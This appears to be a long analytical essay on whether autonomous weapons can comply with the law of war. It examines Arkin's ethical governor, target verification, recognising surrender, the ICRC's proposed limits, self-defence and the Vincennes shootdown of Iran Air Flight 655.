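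In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition covered the convoy, and one of the obligations was "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore went on to the search. It used invented figures for the effect of each weapon on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of knocking out the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
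|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search began with the most effective weapon on board, the GBU-12. The governor ruled out one possible release point because the blast would have damaged the hospital, which is prohibited. It also ruled out any release point that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy wasn't important enough to justify that much harm. It then allowed the strike from a point where the bomb would damage neither building and would cause few civilian casualties, though the people in the taxi might die.

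Their risk depended on the necessity rating that a planner had chosen for the convoy. The rating was 2, which permits a low level of collateral damage. At a rating of 1, the governor would have had to reject the bomb and try the missiles, whose radius of harm is a hundredth as large.

The search procedure is also flawed because it tries weaker weapons only if the strongest one would do too much harm. Once it had found an acceptable release point for the bomb, it never compared the bomb with a Hellfire. One missile had only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, but the drone had four. If each had the same independent chance, together they would have succeeded about 59% of the time. A commander might still have preferred the bomb, but under the law he should consider feasible ways of sparing the taxi, and this procedure skips that comparison. A programmer could correct the flaw in an afternoon,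 which supports Arkin's case, because the same fault is much harder to find and fix in an army of soldiers.

The taxi also shows that the governor, like the rule of proportionality, allows some unintended harm to civilians. A designer who took "spare everyone else" literally would have to set the permitted collateral damage to zero at every level of necessity. That change is easy, but the drone would then attack far less often, and its estimates of harm could still be wrong.

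### Where the label comes from

In both scenarios the target was already labeled "enemy" when the governor started its checks. The governor acts on that label but does not produce it. Arkin and his colleagues call accurate target discrimination in the fog of war a "major assumption" of their research, though they believe that engineers will eventually achieve it.

The certainty threshold doesn't remove the problem, because the governor can't check the certainty score it receives. If the perception system classifies a surveyor with a tripod as a soldier with a mortar at 97% certainty, the error will pass a 95% threshold. Only measurement can show how often real classifiers make such high-certainty errors.

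If a programmer replaced "enemy" with "aggressor" throughout the software, the rules and the search would work as before, but something would have to supply the new label. What that would require depends on what the programmer means by "aggressor".

If an aggressor is anyone fighting for the state that wrongly attacked, planners have to name that state before the mission and enter descriptions of its uniforms, vehicles and radio signals. The perception system then looks for the same things as before, with only the label changed. Each army would name its enemy as the aggressor, so both sides' drones would pass every check while bombing each other's troops.

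If an aggressor is someone morally responsible for a wrongful threat, no camera can establish that a person is one. A well-calibrated perception system would report a certainty far below any reasonable threshold, and the governor would block every shot. A designer under pressure to deliver a working weapon might instead define aggressors by something a camera can detect, such as a rifle, but a civilian acting in self-defence may also carry one.

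The lawful target is closest to what Arkin's team had in mind. Their software has to separate combatants from non-combatants. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner, but here too the perception system has to recognise the surrender first.

"Hostile act" is the easiest term to define for the machine, at least when the act leaves a physical trace. Software could infer from a muzzle flash that a vehicle has just fired, and the governor could then restrict force to such vehicles, whether they belonged to invaders or defenders.

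The prototype therefore addresses compliance well, because it blocks forbidden shots as long as the perception system is right and nobody tampers with the rules. It leaves planners to define an aggressor and relies on a perception system, which Arkin's team did not set out to build, to recognize one.

### Deciding what to attack before launch

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons would leave much of this work to people. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that critics were confusing whether a weapon is lawful with whether a particular use of it is. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful in open desert or far out at sea, if no civilians are there. A commander who sends the same weapon into a town breaks the law, and a court can hold him responsible.

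Schmitt and Thurnher took a similar approach to proportionality. Armed forces already follow a set procedure to estimate collateral damage, and software could follow it too. The value of destroying a target is harder to calculate, because it changes as the battle develops. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set a cautious limit in advance on how much civilian harm a machine may accept when attacking a certain kind of target, such as a tank. Arkin's five levels of necessity work similarly.

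In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, uses NATO's procedure for planned attacks to show how much people decide before an attack. The alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets. Analysts collect intelligence on particular sites and units, which is then checked for accuracy and age. Staff and legal advisers review whether each target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Some places go on a no-strike list. A commander approves a ranked list of the remaining targets, and just before the attack the crew confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

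Armed forces already use software at many of these stages, but Sari writes that no existing system automates the whole sequence. A weapon in flight has less computing power and less information than a headquarters, so he expects autonomous weapons mainly to do the last part, finding individual members of a category that people have already approved.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, shows how narrow the machine's task can be. People decide that the enemy's air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the Harpy matches signals against a stored library, as other radar-homing weapons do. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy abandons the attack. The signal it detects is also what places the radar in the approved category, so the machine has little to interpret.

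The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, compares camera images with what it has learned about a type of target. In standard use, a pilot assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, chooses one and tracks it until impact. This weapon would have to rely on learned visual features that usually go with a military vehicle. If a crane or a farm machine had the same features, the weapon could mistake it for a target, however carefully people had chosen the target category before launch.

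An "aggressors only" weapon would usually have the same weakness, because planners would have to pick features that only tend to accompany aggression. Sari's stages would involve lawyers and intelligence officers, which would make the choice of features more careful but wouldn't make the features more reliable.

Sari doesn't think people can finish verifying targets before launch. The duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, not to its category. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the shape on the road is a launcher or a lorry. When the weapon chooses its own target, nobody knows at launch which object it will find, so part of the verification has to happen in flight. The ICRC objects that machines may not take over legal judgements, but Sari replies that the treaty doesn't reserve every step of verification to people.

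The same difficulty affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is and who is standing near it. Sari sees three options:

- The weapon can send its data back to a person, which slows the attack.
- Software can do the weighing, but he regards current AI as too crude for that.
- The weapon can break off as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would sharply limit its usefulness.

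The last option would have spared the people in Arkin's taxi. Of the three, it also comes closest to a machine that harms only its intended targets.

The military manuals Sari surveyed differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful, which makes it hard to set the governor's certainty threshold. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and excludes "mere speculation". A programmer could translate Norway's standard into anything above 50%, but the others don't specify a number. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and on the danger of misidentifying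 the target. Arkin's design can partly accommodate this, since planners set the thresholds for each mission.

### Rules as formulas and clauses

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 position paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, proposes a design that covers the whole targeting process. Learned programs, such as neural networks, would list the possible attacks, predict the results of each one and score the expected military advantage and civilian harm. To train the scoring program, people would rate many possible results. Explicit rules would then filter out the attacks that fail a legal test. An investigator could see which tests an attack had passed, even without being able to see how the neural network produced its estimates.

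The legal tests are simple enough to write as formulas. Let M stand for the expected military advantage of an attack and H for the expected incidental harm to civilians.

- If two targets offer about the same M, choose the one with the lower H.
- An attack is proportionate only if H/M is no greater than p, the limit beyond which harm counts as excessive.
- Among the available options, choose the one with the lowest H/M.

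Lawyers might object to the last formula because it can select the more harmful of two attacks even when the less harmful one would be enough. Suppose attack A has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2, a ratio of 0.5, while attack B has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10, a ratio of 0.4. If p is 0.5, both attacks are proportionate, and the formula selects B, which does four times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues reason that commanders don't have to accept a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That may justify B if the commander needs the larger advantage, but not if A would achieve his purpose.

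The formulas also need numbers that the law doesn't provide. No treaty gives a value for p, and M and H have to be on scales that make the ratio meaningful. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective. They propose learning the scores from human ratings, so the machine would reproduce the raters' judgement.

Who started the war makes no difference to the tests or to the law behind them, so an invader's system would score the capture of a bridge the same way a defender's system would score its recapture. A programmer could add a filter for aggressors, but it would need the same missing label as Arkin's governor. Kwik and colleagues accept that software that distinguishes combatants from civilians may be very difficult to build, but they expect that distinguishing military from civilian aircraft will soon be feasible.

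A more recent proposal deals with who wrote the rules and who can change them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant to control AI agents in business, government and defence. Under AULA, a military planner would write an ordinary mission order and pair its paragraphs with rules that software can execute. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. An officer would approve the order with a cryptographic signature, and a component called the legal interlock would test each action before the system carried it out.

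The interlock can allow an action, deny it or refer it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, the order could require separate approval from several officers' interlocks, so that one hacked component could not authorise force. The order would also fix an area, a time limit and the permitted classes of target. If the drone lost contact with its base, its authority to act would end at those limits. If someone changed the drone's AI model without permission after its legal review, the next check should detect the change, and the drone could lose its authority to act.

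Compared with Arkin's governor, AULA adds a record of responsibility. If an order defined "aggressors" as all military vehicles east of a river, investigators could see which officer had approved that definition and which data the drone had relied on. The interlock could also reject sensor data that had been altered or came from an unknown source. But genuine data can still be misleading, and the classifier could mistake a farm lorry in an authentic picture for a rocket launcher.

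There is little evidence that any of this works. Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation, and Kwik and colleagues proposed a design but did not build it. Blycha and colleagues illustrate their mission order with an unarmed task in a fictional exercise. A search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains while an onboard chip checks each manoeuvre, even when the radio link fails. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

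Some related software has run on physical robots. In the chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes a system from Bristol that its developers tested on two small humanoid robots. It predicted the consequences of possible actions and checked them against rules about human safety, obedience and self-preservation. He also describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on keeping undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas while they search. Keeping a vehicle out of an area is much easier to program than keeping it from attacking people it must not attack, because the area's boundaries can be drawn on a chart before the mission and don't depend on what anyone inside is doing. Arkin wrote in 2017 that the whole field was in a very early stage of basic research and that its use in battle was probably a decade or two away.

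## The case for human judgement and narrow limits on targets

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that anyone writing a rule for a weapon can decide beforehand which facts will matter. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base during a war. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does it. If he means to sell them, he is only a thief and keeps his protection from attack. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A guard who saw him load the rifles into a van full of stolen televisions would probably guess correctly that he meant to sell them, but nobody drafting the rule would have thought to include that clue.

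The drafter could add televisions afterwards, but the next thief would give himself away by something else, and a clever saboteur might steal a television as cover. Any definition of "aggressor" has the same problem. However long it is, it includes only the signs that somebody anticipated, and a person on the spot can notice others.

This argument works better against written rules, like those in Arkin's ethical governor, than against software trained on examples, which can respond to cues that nobody listed. But trained software still learns from past cases, and its users may not know which cues it has picked up. For example, it may have learned to look for white vans if most of the thieves in the training footage drove them.

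### An assessment made too early

The ICRC argues in its position paper, updated in March 2026, that because the law's duties fall on people, a person has to judge whether each particular attack is lawful. The answer depends on circumstances that change. A hotel is a civilian object until the enemy puts troops in it, and it normally becomes one again when they leave. A bridge can become a military objective when enemy forces are about to cross it.

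The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or where or when. An artillery officer about to fire on a hotel that is out of sight can still ask whether troops are inside. An officer who releases a weapon to search a district for buildings with soldiers in them can't make that check, because the officer doesn't know which building the weapon will strike.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to assess, before activating it, whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC puts the start at activation, since no person takes part in selecting the target after that. The CCW's rules on landmines are similar, in that several apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. On this reading, the user must be satisfied that any strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in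 the area and at any time while the weapon is active. If the user can't be satisfied of that and launches anyway, nobody assesses whether the strikes are lawful.

A commander could meet this standard with a weapon that targets one type of warship for an hour over open sea. In a city, he would have to anticipate who might be near each possible target at each hour, and how much military value the target would have by then. The ICRC concludes that such predictions are possible only if strict limits on the weapon keep the number of possible outcomes small.

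Sari's answer was to let the weapon do some of the verifying in flight. The ICRC objects to machines making legal judgements but accepts that they may carry out technical tasks, so it and Sari disagree less than they appear to when the target is a military radar. Identifying such a radar is a technical task that nearly settles the legal question, because military radars are almost always lawful targets, whereas identifying a lorry leaves that question largely open.

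Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that armies already strike people they can't see. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a cleaner, so the law puts the duty to distinguish on whoever drops it. The pilot of a fast jet strafing a trench can't tell which of the men below he has already wounded. Courts judge him on the information reasonably available at the time, a principle that dates from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. They don't expect him to know what an infantryman climbing into the trench would know, and Wood sees no reason to expect more of someone who launches a drone.

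This means a strike is not unlawful merely because nobody saw the target. But it could also let an army reduce its duties by buying weapons that detect less. The ICRC addresses this problem through the duty of precaution. Using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If a slower weapon would let a person call off the strike, or give civilians a warning first, the law may require the commander to use it. This is not certain, because what is feasible also depends on military considerations, and the slower weapon might get more of the commander's own soldiers killed.

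### Recognising surrender

Surrendering soldiers are a harder test of the claim about judgement than tanks are. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, assumed for the sake of argument that machines could tell military targets from civilian ones and asked whether they could also tell when an enemy had surrendered. Surrender saves lives on both sides because neither has to fight to the end.

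Recognising what a person is doing is harder than recognising that he is a soldier. Sparrow suggested that a machine might identify an enemy soldier as any heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands could still meet that description.

Surrender also depends on shared conventions, and according to the ICRC, there is no single legally agreed way to do it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his weapon and raising his hands may look much like one about to bring the weapon to his shoulder. If he shouts that he gives up, a drone's rotors may drown him out. Badly wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise, since they might lie still, thrash about in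 pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines because the nearest medic is there.

Some soldiers also feign surrender in order to kill, which the law prohibits as perfidy. A weapon that held its fire whenever someone raised his hands would be easy to trick, but one set to discount the gesture would kill people who were really surrendering. The machine has the advantage that Arkin pointed out, because the army may lose only a drone if the surrender is fake.

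Wood thinks critics overstate how hard the law makes it to recognise surrender. Additional Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he then commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The person surrendering has the duty to be clear, so attackers don't have to guess at intentions. The usual signals are visible acts, such as laying down arms and raising hands, waggling an aircraft's wings, or lowering a ship's flag. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise patterns like these and that some autonomous platforms already have this capability.

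He is right that the law does not protect someone who only secretly wishes to surrender, whether the attacker is a soldier or a machine. But it does protect anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and people disagree even about what a white flag means. "Reliably" also has to be measured. A commander would want to know how often the software misses a surrender at night or through dust, and how it treats a man who can lift only one arm.

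Sparrow wrote that if people can recognise surrender, a sophisticated enough machine could too, though he expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of his case rested on the weakness of computer vision in 2015 and is now dated, but his point about context depends less on camera quality.

He also considered four ways round the problem:

- having the weapon ask a human controller for permission to attack;
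- restricting its targets or its munitions;
- giving soldiers beacons with which to signal surrender;
- confining the weapon to particular domains, such as the sea.

He concluded that none was likely to succeed entirely. The beacons would help only soldiers whose own commanders had issued them, and commanders may not want to make surrender easy. Even if a system recognises a surrender, somebody has to accept it, and a small drone can't take a prisoner.

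A weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters more the longer its targets have to give up. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to operate independently between release and impact, from weapons on a "long leash". If a missile strikes a minute after launch, hardly anyone could have surrendered in time, and he accepts that an army may use it even though it can't recognise surrender. But men in a trench with a drone circling overhead all day have hours to surrender and no way of doing it. The ICRC warns that using large swarms of such weapons against people could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

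### Cannot judge, or should not decide

The objections so far have been about what machines can do. Many opponents of autonomous weapons also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however good it becomes. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) separate these two kinds of objection. They describe distinction and proportionality as operational requirements that better machines might, in theory, one day meet. The other objection, based on human dignity, concerns how someone comes to die, so it applies equally however capable the machine is.

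Experiments could strengthen or weaken the first claim. Researchers could show a machine and a group of experienced soldiers the same scenes, including people surrendering, lying wounded or carrying tools that look like weapons, and an opponent trying to fool both the machine and the soldiers. If the machine made fewer wrongful attacks than the soldiers, even in places and weather not covered by its training, it would be hard to keep claiming that machines can't judge under those conditions. If it did well on familiar footage but badly in a new country, critics would have good grounds for keeping it out of new countries.

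A machine doesn't need a perfect record, because soldiers make mistakes too. But the comparison depends on more than average error rates, because soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once.

The claim about dignity doesn't depend on error rates, but it may depend on who makes the decision. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon isn't an agent and decides nothing. It carries out a process, much as a shell follows the path set by its firing position, and only the person who deployed it made a decision. If he is right, the objection must be to what that person did, which was to condemn everyone matching a description without considering any of them. Gunners do this too, so anyone who objects to the drone on these grounds must either object to an artillery barrage as well or explain how the two differ.

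The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it expects their use to break the law and partly because it finds them ethically unacceptable. Better software would weaken only the first reason.

### Limiting what the weapon may strike

If the user has to judge every possible strike in advance, the practical solution is to limit the weapon to very few possible strikes. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would also ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that a commander who uses such a weapon is in effect firing blind. Likely examples are weapons whose machine-learning software changes how they work after activation, and some swarms in which the drones' interactions produce behaviour nobody planned.

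The treaty would then restrict all the other autonomous weapons:

- They could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars.
- They could operate only within a limited area and for a limited time.
- They could make only a limited number of strikes.
- Commanders could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, as far as is feasible. Where it isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself.

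These limits support each other. If the weapon can strike only one type of ship, in a small area of sea, for an hour, the commander can check what else is sailing there. That check would become outdated without the time limit, and the commander would not know what to check for if the type of target were not limited.

Article 36 proposed something similar in 2019, based on the target profile. Its proposal would ban systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, systems whose conditions people can't effectively understand, and systems that target people. Users of other systems would have to understand them and control where and for how long they operate. One attraction of this approach is that an engineer can test a profile, which is a physical or electronic setting, much more easily than whether a weapon "respects civilians".

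States have drafted rules like these before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to find and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. States restricted landmines under the CCW in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. A year later, most of them decided that restrictions were not enough for mines set off by people and banned those, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC proposes the same distinction between people and objects for autonomous weapons.

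These proposals don't use the word "aggressor" or depend on the concept. A tank is military by nature whichever country started the war, so nobody has to decide who broke the UN Charter, what the crew believe or whether an approaching driver means harm. A tank will also usually still be a lawful target when the weapon reaches it, so an assessment made at launch is likely to remain correct.

The drawback is that these limits don't restrict force to aggressors. An invader's weapon could obey all of them and still kill a tank crew defending its own town. Under this scheme, commanders keep bystanders safe by keeping the weapon away from them, and the weapon itself does not judge anyone.

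### Wood's case against a general ban

Wood accepts that the law rules out many uses of autonomous weapons, but he rejects a general ban based on the principle of distinction because he thinks the principle mainly governs how people use weapons. He says critics conflate a weapon's defects with the wrongness of particular uses of it. After an exchange between lawyers and campaigners in 2012, they took care for a while to distinguish the two, but within a few years Sparrow and Human Rights Watch, among others, were conflating them again.

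The charge is fair against anyone who says that no robot could ever tell a combatant from a civilian, since some weapons are used only against incoming missiles. It fits Sparrow less well, who allows some uses even of weapons that can't recognise surrender. The ICRC also distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from indiscriminate attacks with otherwise acceptable weapons. More importantly, the ICRC is asking states to make new law, and the lack of a general ban in today's law doesn't show that states shouldn't adopt one. An army could lawfully lay an anti-personnel mine in a fenced and guarded field, but most states banned such mines because of the harm done by those laid elsewhere.

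Wood's most effective example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Besides the soldiers, five to ten civilians work there as cleaners and secretaries. He supposes the building is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons only moderately well. The drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to choose the drone.

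One can object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, while the drone kills her because it has classed her as one. Wood answers that the commander attacks the headquarters with the same intention either way. Given his numbers, it is hard to prefer the bomb, and a ban on all anti-personnel autonomous weapons would remove the option that kills fewer people.

The example leaves out a third weapon, the same drone with a person watching through its camera and choosing each shot. An operator would seldom mistake a mop for a rifle. Thick walls or jamming might cut the radio link, leaving only Wood's two options, but an army should have to show that the link would fail before it uses the autonomous version. The drone also moves from room to room, which gives the soldiers inside time to put their hands up. It therefore needs to be able to recognise surrender, which the bomb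 doesn't need because it gives them no time to surrender.

The ICRC and Wood disagree most sharply about a weapon that seeks out and attacks tanks in an area where builders are using heavy machinery. Its sensors might mistake an excavator for a tank. The ICRC says that if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack, which no military advantage can justify. Wood would weigh the risk against the military advantage, so the attack could be lawful if destroying the tanks were vital, no more discriminate weapon were available and the expected harm were not excessive. Choosing between these views means deciding whether a predictable misidentification is more like blast damage or more like shooting at the wrong person. There is a reasonable argument for the second, since the weapon steers towards the excavator and its driver.

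### Surrendering crews and borrowed trucks

Even if states adopted all the ICRC's limits, hard cases would remain. Suppose a tank crew opens the hatches and climbs out with raised hands while an autonomous weapon is on its way. The ban on targeting people doesn't help them, because the weapon is aimed at the tank, which still fits the target profile because its engine is hot and its shape hasn't changed. The crew are no longer lawful targets, though the tank may be. Wood acknowledges in a note that surrendering crews, and wounded people lying near vehicles, pose additional challenges, but he doesn't think them insurmountable.

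A supervisor watching the video could call off the strike if the link held and the weapon was slow enough. A designer could also program the weapon to ignore any tank with open hatches, but crews often drive with hatches open, and enemy crews would soon learn to keep them open all the time.

An army may requisition a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, and the truck is then a military objective only while it serves that use. Another truck of the same model may be carrying refugees on the next road. The ICRC's rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking either truck, so a person would have to identify the one carrying soldiers and attack it with a non-autonomous weapon.

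Restricting a weapon to purpose-built military vehicles protects refugees but makes the weapon less useful to the attacker. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have run short of equipment and used civilian vehicles for supplies, assaults and evacuating the wounded. The restricted weapon would miss much of the military traffic in such a war. An army facing these weapons might even move more of its troops into ordinary vans, which would increase the danger to everyone else who drives one.

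The category "military by nature" also has unclear cases. An abandoned tank in a village still looks like a tank, even with children climbing on it, and destroying it may no longer bring any military advantage. The rule that civilians must be absent would cover this case, but only if the commander knows that they are absent and will stay away.

### A road with civilian traffic

The compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published in 2026, includes a scenario that shows how much a commander would need to know without such limits. Two invented states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. Alpha's supply convoys use a country road that Beta's soldiers have attacked several times in recent weeks. Farmers, people going to market and displaced families keep using the road despite warnings. As a convoy approaches, Alpha's observers report Beta infantry gathering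 near a bend, with several civilian vehicles close by and dust in the air. Alpha may attack only Beta forces that it has positively identified and that pose an immediate threat to the route.

The authors supply questions and leave the legal conclusions to their readers. Putting the questions together with the facts of the scenario, Alpha's commander would have to know at least the following before he activated an autonomous weapon:

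- What the weapon treats as a target: people, vehicles or equipment, and from which sensor data.
- How it measures an "immediate threat". A man with a rifle 300 metres from the road might be preparing an ambush, resting or retreating.
- Whether its training data included the clothes, vehicles and farm tools that people use in this district.
- How many civilians will be on the road in the next few minutes, and where they tend to bunch up.
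- How badly dust, vegetation and the shape of the ground affect its sensors, whether it can detect that its own performance has dropped, and what it does then.
- How close civilians can be to the target before its ammunition is likely to hit them.
- Whether it can recognise people who are surrendering or wounded, and break off an attack that has already begun.
- Where Alpha's own patrols and convoy are, and whether the weapon can tell them from the enemy.
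- Whether it can warn people before it fires, and whether a warning would be any use.
- Whether a person can still reach it and stop it once vehicles converge on the bend.
- Whether the soldiers already overlooking the road could do the job with less risk to civilians.

He could settle some of these questions in advance, since engineers can tell him what the training data contained and how far fragments fly. Others can't be answered until the moment of the shot, such as how many civilian cars will be beside the ambush party.

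The compendium describes three ways of using the weapon, which differ in how much he must guess. If it continuously patrols the whole road for soldiers about to attack, he has to foresee hours of traffic and trust the weapon to recognise an ambush before it starts. If it escorts the convoy and fires only at people who are already attacking, the period is short and muzzle flashes are a definite signal to detect, though civilian cars may be very near. If it pursues Beta's soldiers as they scatter after the attack, it will meet wounded and surrendering soldiers, and civilians fleeing along the same tracks.

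The ICRC's rules would forbid all three, because the targets are people and civilians are present. Under Wood's approach, the escort might be lawful and the pursuit probably would not be, depending on how well the particular weapon performs. A fair comparison also has to include the soldiers on the hillside, because the dust obscures their view too and they struggle to keep track of what is happening as the vehicles converge. For every scenario, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. Nobody could answer that for this road without test results for both weapons in similar conditions.

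## Allowing force only in self-defence

The weapon escorting Alpha's convoy would fire only at people who were already attacking. Some people would apply this rule to all machines, letting them use force only in response to an attack. The rule works best against a missile in flight. It gets harder to apply the earlier the machine has to act, because the early signs of an attack are weaker.

### The incoming missile

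A missile heading for a ship is one of the easiest threats to recognise, because no airliner flies just above the water at twice the speed of sound. Nobody is aboard the missile, so a gun that destroys it can't kill a conscript or someone trying to surrender. Even if the ship belongs to an invader and the missile to the country being invaded, the interception itself kills no one unless falling debris hits someone.

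Defenders also have very little time. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 km away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in about 28 seconds. A sailor might manage to check one missile in that time, but an attacker can fire a dozen at once. Leys points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that leaving the defences to a person in that situation may get the whole crew killed when a computer might have saved the ship.

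Many armed forces accepted this argument long ago, and their ships and vehicles carry the automatic defences that the ICRC lists. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, includes among such defences systems that protect places on land, such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. But she notes that installations on land and at sea also defend against aircraft and fast boats, which usually have people in them.

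### What the law of self-defence requires

Kleczkowska, a lawyer at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that the law gives no ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" and does not list permitted weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that proportionality does not always rule out even nuclear weapons. The legal question is therefore whether a particular use of force is necessary and proportionate.

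A state meets the condition of necessity only if it has no peaceful way of stopping the attack, responds without long delay, and aims solely at ending the attack. The last requirement limits which targets it may choose. Proportionality limits the scale of the response. For example, after a mine damaged an American warship, the United States destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The court held in 2003 that this was disproportionate, since the ship had not sunk and nobody had established who laid the mine.

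An interceptor meets these conditions almost automatically. Diplomacy can't stop a missile in the air, the response comes within seconds, and the interceptor hits only the missile. A system that also fires back at the launcher no longer meets them automatically, because there may be people near the launcher and the attack may already be over. Kleczkowska says a possible advantage of fast software is that it could recommend striking a command centre instead of a missile site. That may be good tactics, but the state would have to show that it needed to hit the command centre to stop the attack.

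She places most of the legal responsibility on people who act before the weapon does. Its designers have to program it to respect the law and test it in realistic surroundings. The operator who activates it has to be well trained, know its limitations, and judge whether the time and place are suitable. In her view, a person's involvement after activation matters much less, because by then the weapon is only carrying out earlier choices. But she accepts that designers can't foresee every situation, and that the weapon can be relied on only in the ones they foresaw. Critics she cites fear, for instance, that a machine might mistake a frightened civilian's nervous movements for a threat.

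Her conclusions depend on whether the attack has begun. If an enemy's missile is already in flight, she calls the legality of the systems that intercept it "indisputable". If the enemy has not yet attacked, she thinks a person must authorise any strike. States disagree about what makes a threat imminent, so programmers have no settled rule to put into the software. They would also have to specify what evidence it should use, how it should choose a target when nobody has fired, and how it should establish that force is the last resort. She expects states to use software to warn of imminent threats but to leave the decision to strike first to people.

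Someone still has to establish whether an attack has begun, and people and machines have both got this wrong.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that Arkin cites, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, as a diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a long assessment by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer.

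The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was applying a rule about self-defence. The navy had revised its rules of engagement after an attack on the USS Stark in 1987. The new rules made clear that captains could act on hostile intent without waiting to be shot at. The Americans had also warned pilots that they could be in danger if they failed to identify themselves or flew threateningly.

That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and the ship was fighting at least two groups of them when the Airbus took off for Dubai. The plane was in the air for seven minutes. Rogers had less than five of these to decide, while it came five or six miles closer every minute. He had several reasons to suspect it:

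| Sign | Why it seemed hostile | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Iran had launched fighters from Bandar Abbas, some of them in support of an attack in April | Airliners used it too |
| Departure time | It was 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure | The flight was late |
| Identification signal | The crew reported a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | The Airbus was not sending that code |
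| Course | It was heading for the ship, three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor | The corridor was 20 miles wide |
| Altitude | A sailor reported that it was descending | It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Radio | Nobody answered repeated warnings | Crowe believed its crew were not monitoring the distress frequency |

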